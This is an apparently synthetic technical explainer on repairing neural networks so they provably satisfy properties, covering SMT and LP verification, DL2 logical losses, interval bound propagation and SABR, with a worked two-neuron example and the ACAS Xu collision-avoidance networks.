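# Repairing neural networks by regularisation, SMT solving and linear programming: what each method guarantees and where it stops

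## The repair problem and what counts as a guarantee

Neural network repair, which some papers call "editing", means changing a trained network so that it satisfies a requirement it violated before. Training fits a network to a finite set of examples, and a network that does well on all of them can still go wrong on the inputs in between. That hardly matters in a film recommender, but if a network tells an aircraft which way to turn, an engineer may want to write down a rule, such as "never advise a turn towards a nearby intruder", and know for certain that it holds on every input it covers. Such a rule is called a property, and it requires every input in a given set to produce an output in a given set.

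Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) explain in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* why the two obvious remedies, retraining and fine-tuning, are not enough. Retraining on the old data plus the failures can take days or weeks, the old data may be private or lost, and the new network can have new faults. Fine-tuning, which runs more gradient descent on the failures alone, takes less computation, but the network tends to forget other things it had learned. Neither method guarantees anything about untested inputs. If gradient descent fails to find a repair, one may still exist, so the engineer can only try again with another learning rate.

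### Networks, linear regions and polytopes

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, written together as θ, and N(x; θ) is the network's output on input x. Most repair methods assume that the activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is active on an input when the number entering its ReLU is positive.

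One small network will serve as the running example. It has one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

f(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

The property it must satisfy is:

−0.8 ≤ f(x) ≤ −0.4 for every x in [0.5, 1.5]

Both come from Sotoudeh and Thakur, whose version has a third neuron that is inactive for every positive input and so has no effect here.

An input's activation pattern is the set of neurons that are active on it. Inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, where the network is a single linear function. Between 0 and 1 only the first neuron is active, and f(x) = −x. Above 1 both are active, and f(x) = −x + (x − 1) = −1. So the output is −0.5 at x = 0.5, passes −0.8 at x = 0.8, falls to −1 at x = 1 and stays there. The property fails for every x above 0.8, which is 70% of the interval.

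The interval [0.5, 1.5] is the simplest kind of polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. A polytope can be described by linear inequalities, one per side (x ≥ 0.5 and x ≤ 1.5), or by its vertices, the corners (0.5 and 1.5). In one dimension the two lists are equally long, but a box in d dimensions has 2d sides and 2^d corners. A five-dimensional box has 10 sides and 32 corners, while a box around a 28-by-28-pixel image has 1,568 sides and far more corners than any computer could list. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that no known algorithm converts either description into the other in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) for all polytopes. A method that needs the vertices is therefore impractical for high-dimensional boxes.

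### The formal problem

Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, define the problem as follows. Given a network with parameters θ, an input polytope P and an output polytope Q, find new parameters θ′ that

minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖ such that, for every x in P, N(x; θ′) lies in Q.

In the running example, P is [0.5, 1.5] and Q is [−0.8, −0.4]. Robustness of an image classifier can be written the same way, with P as a small box around one image and Q as the set of outputs in which the correct label has the highest score. A rule that allows either of two answers does not fit this form as well, because the allowed outputs then form a union of polytopes. A method must pick one of the polytopes in advance or handle each one separately.

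The norm ‖θ′ − θ‖ measures the size of the change. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all parameters, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute change. The change is kept small because a small change will probably leave the rest of the network's behaviour alone, but this is not guaranteed and can fail badly, even with two neurons.

The task is point repair if P is a finite list of inputs, and region repair if P contains infinitely many. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction.

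### Checking a network that stays fixed

Suppose first that the parameters are fixed and we only want to know whether the property holds for all x in P. A program that answers this is a verifier. The standard approach is to search for a counterexample, which is an x in P that violates the property, because proving that none exists proves the property.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can carry out the search. It decides whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints can be satisfied. Cohen and Stricman (2022) describe its two parts in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*. One part treats each constraint as a true-or-false variable and chooses which ones to make true. The other checks whether any numbers satisfy all the chosen constraints together. If none do, the solver backtracks and tries a different choice.

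For a ReLU network, each choice is whether a neuron is active or inactive. Suppose the solver searches for an x in [0.5, 1.5] with f(x) < −0.8. If the second neuron is inactive, then x ≤ 1 and −x < −0.8. Both hold at x = 0.9, so the solver returns 0.9 as a counterexample. If we lower the first neuron's weight from 1 to 0.8, the same search finds no counterexample. With the second neuron inactive, x ≤ 1 and −0.8x < −0.8 cannot both hold, and with it active, x ≥ 1 and 0.2x − 1 < −0.8 cannot both hold. Two similar cases rule out outputs above −0.4, so the altered network satisfies the property.

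Each case is a set of linear inequalities, which a linear program (LP) solver can check in polynomial time. An LP minimises a linear quantity under linear inequalities. The difficulty is the number of cases, up to 2^n for n neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided most of them by delaying the choice between cases. Its solver temporarily allows the values before and after a ReLU to be inconsistent, corrects these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits into two cases only for a neuron that keeps causing them. Often, after splits on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds on the remaining values determined the cases for all the others.

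Verification is still hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete, which means roughly that anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but nobody knows a way to find one in polynomial time. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) closed a gap in one half of the argument and showed that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with a single layer.

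Ma and colleagues divide verifiers into two kinds. Complete verifiers give a definite yes or no given enough time, and those built on constraint solvers can handle networks of hundreds of neurons, by their account. Incomplete verifiers can handle about 100,000 neurons, but the bounds they compute on the output may be too wide, so they sometimes fail to prove a property that is true. The field is mature enough to have a yearly contest with common file formats and hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest round.

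### Why repair is harder than checking

Cohen and Stricman write the two questions one under the other, and the difference is a few symbols:

- Checking: for all x in P, N(x; θ) lies in Q.
- Repair: there exists θ′ such that for all x in P, N(x; θ′) lies in Q.

Searching for a violation is no longer enough, because one violating input x rules out only one candidate θ′ and leaves infinitely many others. Repair has to search among these candidates, and confirming any one of them takes a full verification run, which is itself a hard problem.

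Problems with this pattern are typical of the complexity class Σ₂P, one level above NP. A problem is in Σ₂P if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time with an oracle for NP problems. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that repair is in this class if the new parameters must come from a finite grid of values. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (2026) notes that the same pattern underlies known hardness results for shrinking logical formulas. It seems to be an open question whether repair is among the hardest problems in Σ₂P. Cohen and Stricman state that it is, but Wurm, writing later, only conjectures this.

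A second difficulty is that repair makes the constraints nonlinear. When the network is fixed, its weights are known numbers, and a term like 0.8x is linear in the unknown x. In repair the weight is also unknown, so the term becomes w·x, a product of two unknowns, which linear solvers cannot handle. Wurm shows that this makes the problem much harder even for networks with no ReLUs, whose neurons just output their weighted sums. Checking such a network with fixed parameters takes a single linear program. If the parameters can also vary, even within very narrow ranges, deciding whether some choice of parameters and input produces a bad output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Wurm places repair with continuous parameters one complexity level above that.

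Point repair removes the "for all" because it covers only a finite list of inputs. Each input gives one condition, in which x is a known number. If the input is 1.5, the term w·x becomes 1.5w, which is linear in w. The conditions still contain products between the weights of different layers, unless the method changes the weights of only one layer. They also still contain the ReLU cases, which make even single-layer point repair NP-hard.

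### How small can a repair be?

If a repair to the running example changes only the four weights and biases of the hidden layer, its ℓ1 size, which is the sum of the absolute changes to those parameters, must be at least 0.2. At x = 1 the output is −1 and must rise to at least −0.8, a move of at least 0.2. Changing a hidden neuron's weight or bias by some amount moves the neuron's input by the same amount, because the weight is multiplied by x = 1. A ReLU's output moves by at most as much as its input, and the output layer multiplies it by −1 or +1, which doesn't alter the size of the move. The network's output at x = 1 therefore can't move by more than the ℓ1 size of the repair.

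Four different changes to one parameter have exactly this size and bring f(1) to −0.8:

| Change to the hidden layer | f(0.5) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.5) | Property holds on [0.5, 1.5] | f(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1 | −1 | No | −1 |
| First bias from 0 to −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No | −0.8 |
| Second weight from 1 to 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.82 | −0.8 | −0.7 | No | 1 |
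| First weight from 1 to 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.72 | −0.8 | −0.7 | Yes | 1 |
| Second bias from −1 to −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Yes | −0.8 |

Lowering the first bias fixes the violation at x = 1 but creates one at x = 0.5, where the original network had none. New violations like this are an expected risk of repairing one counterexample at a time.

Raising the second weight gives a network that is correct at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which are the two ends of the interval and the point where the original network bends. It would therefore count as a valid point repair for those three inputs. Yet the property fails between 0.8 and 1, because the new weight also moved the bend from x = 1 to about x = 0.83. A parameter in a ReLU network affects both the slope within a linear region and where that region ends. Much of the work on repair with linear programs is about controlling how these boundaries move.

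The last two changes repair the network, and both are minimal because 0.2 is the lower bound. So a network can have more than one minimal repair, and these repairs can produce different outputs away from P. At x = 10, for example, the original network outputs −1. Changing the second bias raises this to −0.8, while changing the first weight raises it to 1.

### Guarantees and measurements

Authors use the word "guarantee" for several separate things, and a method may have one of them without the others.

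A method is sound if every network it returns satisfies the property. When the property covers the whole of a specified input set, soundness makes a repair provable. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that never returns a network is sound.

It is complete if it finds a repair whenever one exists in the class of changes it considers, and the class is the important part. Suppose a method may only add a constant to the output of f. The output at x = 1 needs at least 0.2 more, and the output at x = 0.5 can bear at most 0.1 more, so no repair of this kind exists and a complete method will say so. The answer is correct, and it says nothing about methods that may change a weight. (A complete verifier is a different thing, as above: it always reaches a verdict on one fixed network.)

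Minimality also depends on the class of changes allowed and the norm used to measure them. It bounds how far the parameters move but not how far the outputs move, as f(10) shows.

Methods also differ in whether they are guaranteed to terminate. A loop that alternates between fine-tuning a network and calling a verifier until the network passes is sound if the verifier is, but it may run forever. Polynomial running time is a stronger guarantee, but its strength depends on what the time is polynomial in. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that their region repair takes polynomial time in the size of the specification and the number of vertices of the linear regions inside P, but the number of linear regions can be exponential.

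All these guarantees apply to an idealised network that computes with real numbers. Actual networks and most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Katz and colleagues say their safeguards against rounding errors raise confidence in the answers but do not make the solver strictly sound. Wurm similarly argues that tools that search over continuous parameters and then round the result have switched from one problem to another in complexity terms, and he thinks developers should state which one their tool solves.

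Other qualities are matters of measurement, and no theorem supplies them:

- Efficacy is the share of the specified inputs or regions on which the repaired network is correct. For a sound method that returns a network it is 100% by definition. For other methods, sampling can only estimate it on a region, and an incomplete verifier gives only a lower bound.
- Drawdown is the accuracy lost on inputs that the repair was not meant to change: accuracy before minus accuracy after, on a separate test set.
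- Generalisation is the accuracy gained on inputs that resemble the repaired ones but were not in the specification, for instance other foggy photographs after a repair for a few of them.
- Time is the running time of the repair.

Tao and Thakur rank efficacy first and consider the accuracy figures relevant only once efficacy reaches 100%. That seems right for an aircraft controller, but the owner of a photo classifier might reasonably prefer 98% efficacy with no drawdown to 100% efficacy with a drawdown of twenty points.

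### The ACAS Xu networks

A recurring safety-critical test case in this literature is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its logic was originally a table of scores for each possible manoeuvre, which at over 2 GB was too big for certified avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) showed that a neural network could replace the table in a thousandth of the space. The version that researchers verify and repair is an early prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading and the two speeds), 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers, and five outputs. The outputs score the advisories "clear of conflict",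 "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right", and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Networks are usually named N with two indices, as in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), so N₂,₉ is the network for a previous "weak left" and the longest time. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, φ1 to φ10. Property φ2 failed on 35 networks, which they report as acceptable behaviour. Property φ8 requires N₂,₉ to advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" over a large region, and after about eleven hours their solver found an input for which it advises neither. Properties of this kind concern one advisory at a time. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) follows the networks and the aircraft together over time and finds that the compressed prototype is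 unsafe, so a network that passes all ten properties can still be part of an unsafe system.

### Three families of methods

Tao and Thakur sort the existing methods into three families. Regularisation adds a term to the training loss that grows with the violation of the property, so that gradient descent reduces the violation along with the ordinary error. SMT-based methods, such as the one Goldberger, Adi and colleagues proposed in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (2020), use a solver to search for new parameters, which takes exponential time in the worst case. LP-based methods restrict or approximate the problem so that linear programming can solve it.

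The grouping comes from researchers with a stake in it, since Thakur co-authored three of the LP-based methods and Tao co-authored two. They acknowledge that the earlier LP-based methods are efficient only because those methods handle a restricted class of problems. Other authors classify repair methods differently. *PRUNE* (2025) separates them by what changes in the network, distinguishing retraining, modification of selected weights, and the addition of a patch network. Ma and colleagues consider only whether a method comes with a proof. Grouping by solver is a fair guide to how much computation a method needs but a poorer guide to what it guarantees, since a regularised network that then passes a sound verifier has as strong a guarantee as any other. Some methods also don't fit neatly into one group. DeepSaDe runs an SMT solver inside training, while ProRepair, by Ma and colleagues, uses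 a verifier to guide its repair steps and solves no linear program for the new parameters.

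## DL2: the property as a term in the training loss

Regularisation methods add a term for the property to the training loss, the number that gradient descent reduces. The term must be zero when the property holds and positive when it fails. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) showed in *DL2* (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic) how to derive such a term from almost any logical rule. In 2024 Tao and Thakur still considered DL2 the state of the art in regularised training for properties that contain a "for all". Fischer and colleagues designed DL2 for training, but an engineer can also use it for repair by training the already trained network further with the extra term.

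### From logic to a loss

The user writes the property as comparisons joined by "and", "or" and "not". The quantities compared can be anything differentiable almost everywhere: a constant, an output, the value of a hidden neuron, the distance between two outputs. DL2 then builds the loss L from these rules:

| Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|
| s ≤ t | max(s − t, 0) |
| s ≠ t | ξ if s = t, otherwise 0 |
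| s = t | L(s ≤ t) + L(t ≤ s) |
| s < t | L(s ≤ t) + L(s ≠ t) |
| A and B | L(A) + L(B) |
| A or B | L(A) · L(B) |

Here ξ is a positive constant, which Fischer and colleagues set to 1 and found to matter little. DL2 has no rule for translating "not" into a loss, so it moves each "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison, then replaces that comparison with its opposite. For example, "not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)", and "not (s ≤ t)" becomes "t < s". An implication, "if A then B", becomes "(not A) or B", as *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) states.

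No loss is negative, so a sum is zero only when both parts are zero, and a product is zero only when at least one factor is. This gives the paper's one theorem, that L is zero exactly when the constraint holds.

At a single input x, the property of the running example is "−0.8 ≤ f(x) and f(x) ≤ −0.4", so its loss is

L = max(−0.8 − f(x), 0) + max(f(x) + 0.4, 0).

For the original network, the loss is 0 at x = 0.5, 0.1 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 1. In this case it is the distance from the output to the allowed interval.

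For more complicated properties, a positive loss is harder to interpret. "A and A" has twice the loss of A. If A has loss 2 and B has loss 3, then "A or B" has loss 6, although it is easier to satisfy than A alone. The advantage of DL2's translation is that it usually gives gradient descent a nonzero gradient. Fischer and colleagues compare it with an earlier translation, Probabilistic Soft Logic, on the requirement that two numbers both equal 1. If both start at 0.2, the earlier loss is flat and gradient descent cannot move. The DL2 loss is |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|, so gradient descent increases both numbers.

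### "For all inputs" as a search for a violation

The rules so far score one input at a time. To handle "for all", DL2 alternates between an adversary, which looks for violations, and an optimiser, which trains them away. For each batch of training examples it does the following:

1. Around each example, it runs a gradient search for an input z that violates the property, by minimising L(not φ), where φ is the property. This loss is zero exactly at a violation.
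2. It takes one gradient step on the parameters to reduce L(φ) at the inputs found, plus the ordinary task loss. A coefficient λ sets the weight of the logical term.

The search must stay inside the input set P. When P is a box, a ball or a line segment, DL2 removes conditions such as "z lies in P" from the formula and moves z back to the nearest point of P after each step. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of attacking image classifiers. Fischer and colleagues first considered including these conditions in the loss, but the terms then differ in magnitude and the search tends to optimise one and neglect the other.

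The search can miss violations even in one dimension. In the running example, "not φ" is "f(x) < −0.8 or f(x) > −0.4". For x between 0.5 and 0.8 the property holds, and the search minimises (0.8 − x)(x − 0.4), which peaks at x = 0.6. From x = 0.7 the search moves up and soon passes 0.8, where the violations begin. From x = 0.55 it moves down towards x = 0.4, where the output would break the upper limit, but the projection stops it at 0.5. It ends there without finding a violation, although the property fails at every x above 0.8, up to the end of the interval at 1.5. A few random restarts would solve the problem here, but no practical number of restarts gives certainty in a box around a 784-pixel image.

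A successful DL2 search may not find the worst violation either, because L(not φ) is zero at every violation and the search may stop at a mild one. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), by contrast, describes property-guided training as a search for the input with the highest loss. Even with a perfect search, DL2's stated goal is to find parameters that maximise the probability that the property holds around an example drawn from the data distribution.

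### How the penalty competes with the task

Suppose the search does find x = 1, and training may change only the first hidden weight, u, which starts at 1. Then f(1) = −u, and the lower limit requires u ≤ 0.8. Let the task loss be (u − 1)², so the original weight fits the training data best.

A common way to penalise the violation is to square it. Training then minimises (u − 1)² + λ(u − 0.8)² while u is above 0.8, and setting the derivative to zero gives

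u = (1 + 0.8λ)/(1 + λ).

This exceeds 0.8 by 0.2/(1 + λ), so the constraint fails for every finite λ. The squared penalty becomes very flat near the boundary, where its gradient is too small to offset that of the task loss.

DL2's rule for "≤" gives a hinge penalty instead, λ · max(u − 0.8, 0), whose slope stays at λ all the way down to the boundary. The minimum is at u = 1 − λ/2 when λ is below 0.4, and at exactly u = 0.8 when λ is 0.4 or more.

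| λ | u with squared penalty | u with hinge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.967 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.943 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.8 |
| 99 | 0.802 | 0.8 |

A hinge can meet the constraint exactly if λ is at least as large as the slope of the task loss at the boundary, which is 0.4 here. For a real network, nobody knows that slope in advance. Fischer and colleagues used values of λ from 0.01 to 0.2 in their supervised experiments and 0.6 in a semi-supervised one. Finite steps cause another problem. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, u ends up moving back and forth across the boundary, between about 0.74 and 0.84, so training may well stop on the wrong side.

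Meeting the constraint at x = 1 also does not guarantee the property on the whole interval. With u = 0.8 the network happens to be correct throughout. But suppose the first neuron's bias b can change as well, with task loss (u − 1)² + b². At x = 1 the weight and the bias have the same effect on the output, so gradient descent moves them equally and, with a large enough λ, the minimum is at u = 0.9 and b = −0.1. Now f(1) = −0.8, as required, but f(0.5) = −0.35, which breaks the upper limit at an input where the original network was correct. A later search may or may not find this violation.

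### Flat spots and easy branches

The theorem identifies the points where the loss is zero, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent reaches one. Suppose earlier training has pushed the first weight to −1. At x = 0.9 both neurons are then inactive, the output is 0 and the loss is 0.4, yet the gradient is zero for every hidden weight and bias. Good repairs exist, but a gradient step at this input cannot move towards any of them. Larger networks have more ways around such spots, but training isn't guaranteed to find one.

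The loss for "A or B" is L(A) · L(B), whose gradient scales the push on A by L(B) and the push on B by L(A). The branch that is closer to being true therefore gets the stronger push, even if the engineer intended the other one.

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They replaced the labels of all the sixes with a rule: if the image turned upside down is a nine, then the image is a six. A network trained with DL2 satisfied the rule on 91.3% of the sixes, in every case by not recognising the upside-down image as a nine. It never predicted "six", and its overall accuracy was 89.3%, against 89.4% without the rule. Satisfying the rule this way lowers the loss as defined, so better optimisation would not have helped. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts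 in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes such shortcuts as a particular problem when rules supply most of the supervision. For a safety property, the engineer may not care whether the rule holds because its condition is false or because its conclusion is true. But a rule such as "if an intruder is close, turn away" is no use if the network satisfies it by misjudging what is close.

### DL2's own experiments

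Fischer and colleagues used DL2 to train VGG-16, an image network, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), with labels for only a fifth of the training images. The classes fall into 20 groups, such as people or trees, and the rule required the total probability of each group to be close to 0 or close to 1. The share of test images that satisfied the rule rose from 74.80% to 90.85%, and accuracy rose from 45.20% to 47.40%. They also trained a network to predict shortest distances in graphs of 15 nodes from the logical definition of distance alone. Its mean squared error was 0.103, close to the 0.0895 of a network trained on the correct answers.

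The supervised tests are closer to repair. Some of the rules covered every image in a box around a test image, with each pixel free to move by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three results show the range:

| Rule and data set | Accuracy, without → with DL2 | Rule satisfied, without → with DL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness in a box, CIFAR-10 | 92.18% → 92.18% | 0% → 99.95% |
| Bounded rate of change in a box, Fashion-MNIST | 92.79% → 81.10% | 0% → 98.64% |
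| Blended images give blended outputs, MNIST | 98.27% → 97.60% | 17.58% → 42.19% |

The second row shows a drop of almost twelve points, and in the third the rule still fails more often than it holds. The network in the first row misclassifies 8% of the test images, so it can't be giving the correct class a high probability in the neighbourhood of 99.95% of them. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of rule as a lower bound on the raw score of the correct class, which does not stop the label from changing. A network can meet such a bound by raising all ten scores together.

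The inner search takes the most computation. Fischer and colleagues report an overhead of roughly 2 times for rules about training images only and 10 times for rules about boxes. However, the robustness rule on MNIST, with 50 search steps, took about 60 times as long per epoch (866 seconds against 14).

This still takes less computation than solving an NP-hard problem. The method needs only gradients, so it works for any differentiable architecture and for networks far too large for an SMT solver. Fischer and colleagues also used the same losses to search for inputs with specified properties, on networks as large as ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Most searches succeeded within 40 seconds. However, when the task was to find an adversarial image close to a given ImageNet photograph, only one search in ten succeeded within two minutes, and a search can fail even when a solution exists.

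The logic can also express more than the polytope form of the repair problem. A rule that allows either of two advisories, like φ8 for the ACAS Xu networks, becomes a product of two losses. Rules can also compare the outputs for two inputs or contain nonlinear terms.

### What a verifier finds afterwards

Flinkow and colleagues ran the check that the 2019 experiments lacked. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST with several logical losses and then passed them to Marabou, a complete verifier. The rule was again a lower bound on the correct class's score, this time with pixels free to move by 0.1. With DL2 training:

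- a gradient search that used DL2's own loss found no violation around any test image;
- a search with a different loss found none around 62.7% of them;
- the verifier proved the rule for 24.2% of a random sample of test images and ran out of time, at 30 seconds each, on another 29.2%.

For nearly half the sample, the verifier found a violation that DL2's search had missed. These are averages over five runs, and the last two percentages varied by 10 and 20 points between runs. Training with DL2 did help, because without it the verifier proved the rule for only 2.0% of the sample. In a box half as wide, the verifier proved the rule for 95.6% of the sample with DL2 and 66.6% without.

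Flinkow and colleagues suspect that one reason is that DL2's loss is 0 once a constraint holds. The loss then has no gradient, so a search that tries to increase it has no direction to follow. In the running example, the loss is flat for all x from 0.5 to 0.8. This may be somewhat unfair to the original method, because Flinkow and colleagues maximise L(φ), whereas Fischer and colleagues minimise L(not φ), which does slope in that range. In either case, if the search used in training finds no violation, that is only weak evidence that the property holds.

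### Relatives and successors

*Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) introduces a common language for defining and comparing the different ways of translating logic into a loss. Other methods change how training uses the loss.

*Semantic loss*, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2018, treats the outputs as probabilities and penalises a low probability that the whole rule is true. Unlike DL2, it gives logically equivalent rules the same loss. But it covers only true-or-false statements about outputs, and it has to account for every combination of truth values that satisfies the rule, which becomes intractable for large rules. In the test with the missing sixes, semantic loss produced the same shortcut as DL2.

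Li and colleagues' remedy gives each branch of an "or" a weight and trains the weights along with the network, so that different inputs can satisfy the rule in different ways. In the same test, it reached 98.8% accuracy and predicted "six" for 97.7% of the sixes. Li and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with the same architecture and number of labelled images. This time DL2 lowered the share of images that satisfied the group rule from 63.0% to 31.2%, although it raised the share on two other architectures. Their tolerance may differ from the original, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the reversal suggests that DL2 is sensitive to its settings.

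*Primal-dual training* removes the need to guess λ by treating it as a variable that grows while the constraint is violated and shrinks when the constraint is satisfied with a margin. In the running example, the updates leave λ and u unchanged at λ = 0.4 and u = 0.8. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for methods of this type when requirements are non-negotiable. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of 20 step sizes for the adaptive method did. Their main criticism concerns penalties on the constrained quantity itself. They exempt classical penalties on violations, which the hinge resembles, but a fixed λ still takes effort to tune.

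Results with deep networks have been mixed. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) reported that such training did worse than simple penalties on image networks, whereas *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) found far fewer violations in applications such as energy networks, though some remained. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a constraint satisfied on the training data may fail on new data.

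The newest work, by Flinkow and colleagues, changes the logic itself. Their quantitative linear logic (QLL) drops the cut-off at zero, so s ≤ t has the loss s − t, and a negative loss means the constraint holds with a margin. "And" becomes a smooth version of the maximum, (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) for losses a and b, which approaches the true maximum as p grows. "Or" becomes a smooth minimum. The gradient never vanishes, so training keeps widening the margin after the constraint holds. On the MNIST rule above, the verifier proved the rule for 93.4% of the sample after QLL training. An older logic with the same unbounded scale did equally well, so that result is due to the scale rather than the new connectives. On a harder rule, which required the correct class to keep the highest score when pixels changed by 0.2, QLL reached 46.0% and DL2 10.4%. The networks were small, and the team used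 the same settings for every logic.

Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, consider DL2's theorem of little use because the loss never reaches zero in practice and the theorem gives no meaning to a small nonzero loss. For rules without "for all", they prove that their own loss corresponds exactly to a degree of satisfaction. This makes the loss at a single input easier to interpret, but it doesn't cover the inputs between the samples. Flinkow and colleagues also have no bound showing that a low loss guarantees the property. A proof has to come from either a loss built on worst-case bounds over the whole region or a verifier that checks the finished network. Tao and Thakur's combination of DL2 and a verifier repaired 185 of 423 benchmark problems within ten minutes each.

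## Certified training and repair with a verifier in the loop

A loss that covers a whole region needs a bound on the worst output over that region. The bound must be quick to compute, because training recomputes it for every example at every step. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest way to get one, passes a box through the network layer by layer and keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron.

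### Interval bound propagation

For a layer that computes Wx + b, IBP turns a box with centre c and radius r into a box with centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, it applies the function to both limits. On the running example, with x in [0.5, 1.5], this gives:

1. The first neuron receives x and outputs a value in [0.5, 1.5].
2. The second neuron receives x − 1, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and outputs a value in [0, 0.5].
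3. The network subtracts the first value from the second, so its output lies in [−1.5, 0].

The true range is [−1, −0.5], a third as wide. IBP gives a wider range because it treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently, although both depend on the same x. Its lower limit of −1.5 needs the first neuron to be 1.5, which requires x = 1.5, and the second to be 0, which requires x ≤ 1, so no input can produce it.

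The bound is sound because the interval contains every output the network can produce. If the interval lies inside [−0.8, −0.4], the property holds. But a network can satisfy the property and still fail this test. With the first weight lowered to 0.8, the true range is exactly [−0.8, −0.4], but IBP gives [−1.2, 0.1].

The error grows with depth. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear and convolutional layers multiply the width of the box by 10 to 100. The ReLUs shrink it, but by much less. Unless training has specifically kept the boxes small, their width grows exponentially with the number of layers.

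### Putting the bound into the loss

Certified training computes the loss from the worst-case bound instead of from an actual output. For a classifier, it takes the highest value that each wrong class's score minus the correct class's score could reach, and puts these values into the usual cross-entropy loss. In the running example, DL2's penalty can be applied to the lower limit l and the upper limit u:

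L = max(−0.8 − l, 0) + max(u + 0.4, 0).

The original network has a loss of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. The network with first weight 0.8 already satisfies the property, but its loss is 0.9, so gradient descent would keep changing it.

The loss can reach zero only if the widths of the two neurons' intervals add up to at most 0.4. The smallest change to the hidden layer that achieves this lowers the first weight to 0.4, raises the first bias to 0.2 and lowers the second weight to 2/3. This change has an ℓ1 size of about 1.13, compared with 0.2 for a minimal repair. The second neuron is then inactive on the whole interval, and the network computes the straight line −0.4x − 0.2.

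A similar effect occurs in real networks, where researchers call it over-regularisation. Müller and colleagues compared an IBP-trained image network with one from adversarial training, which trains on the worst inputs that a gradient search finds. When each pixel could change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, IBP's bounds left only 1.2% of the ReLUs in the IBP-trained network free to switch between active and inactive, compared with 65.5% in the other network. This makes the IBP-trained network much easier to verify. However, 26.2% of its neurons were active on ordinary images, compared with 36.5% in the other, and networks with fewer active neurons classify less accurately.

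### Smaller boxes and mixed bounds

Müller and colleagues' own method, SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), keeps IBP but applies it to a smaller box. For each training example, it does the following:

1. It runs a gradient search for the input with the highest loss in the full box.
2. It places a box around that input, with a radius λ times the original one, and shifts it if necessary so that it stays inside the full box.
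3. It computes the IBP bound on the small box and trains on that.

With λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. Suppose λ is 0.2 in the running example and the search ends at x = 1. The small box is [0.9, 1.1], and IBP gives [−1.1, −0.8]. The lower limit is now close to the true minimum of −1, but the upper limit is wrong for the full interval because f(0.5) = −0.5. SABR's bounds are therefore unsound during training, but they estimate the worst case more accurately.

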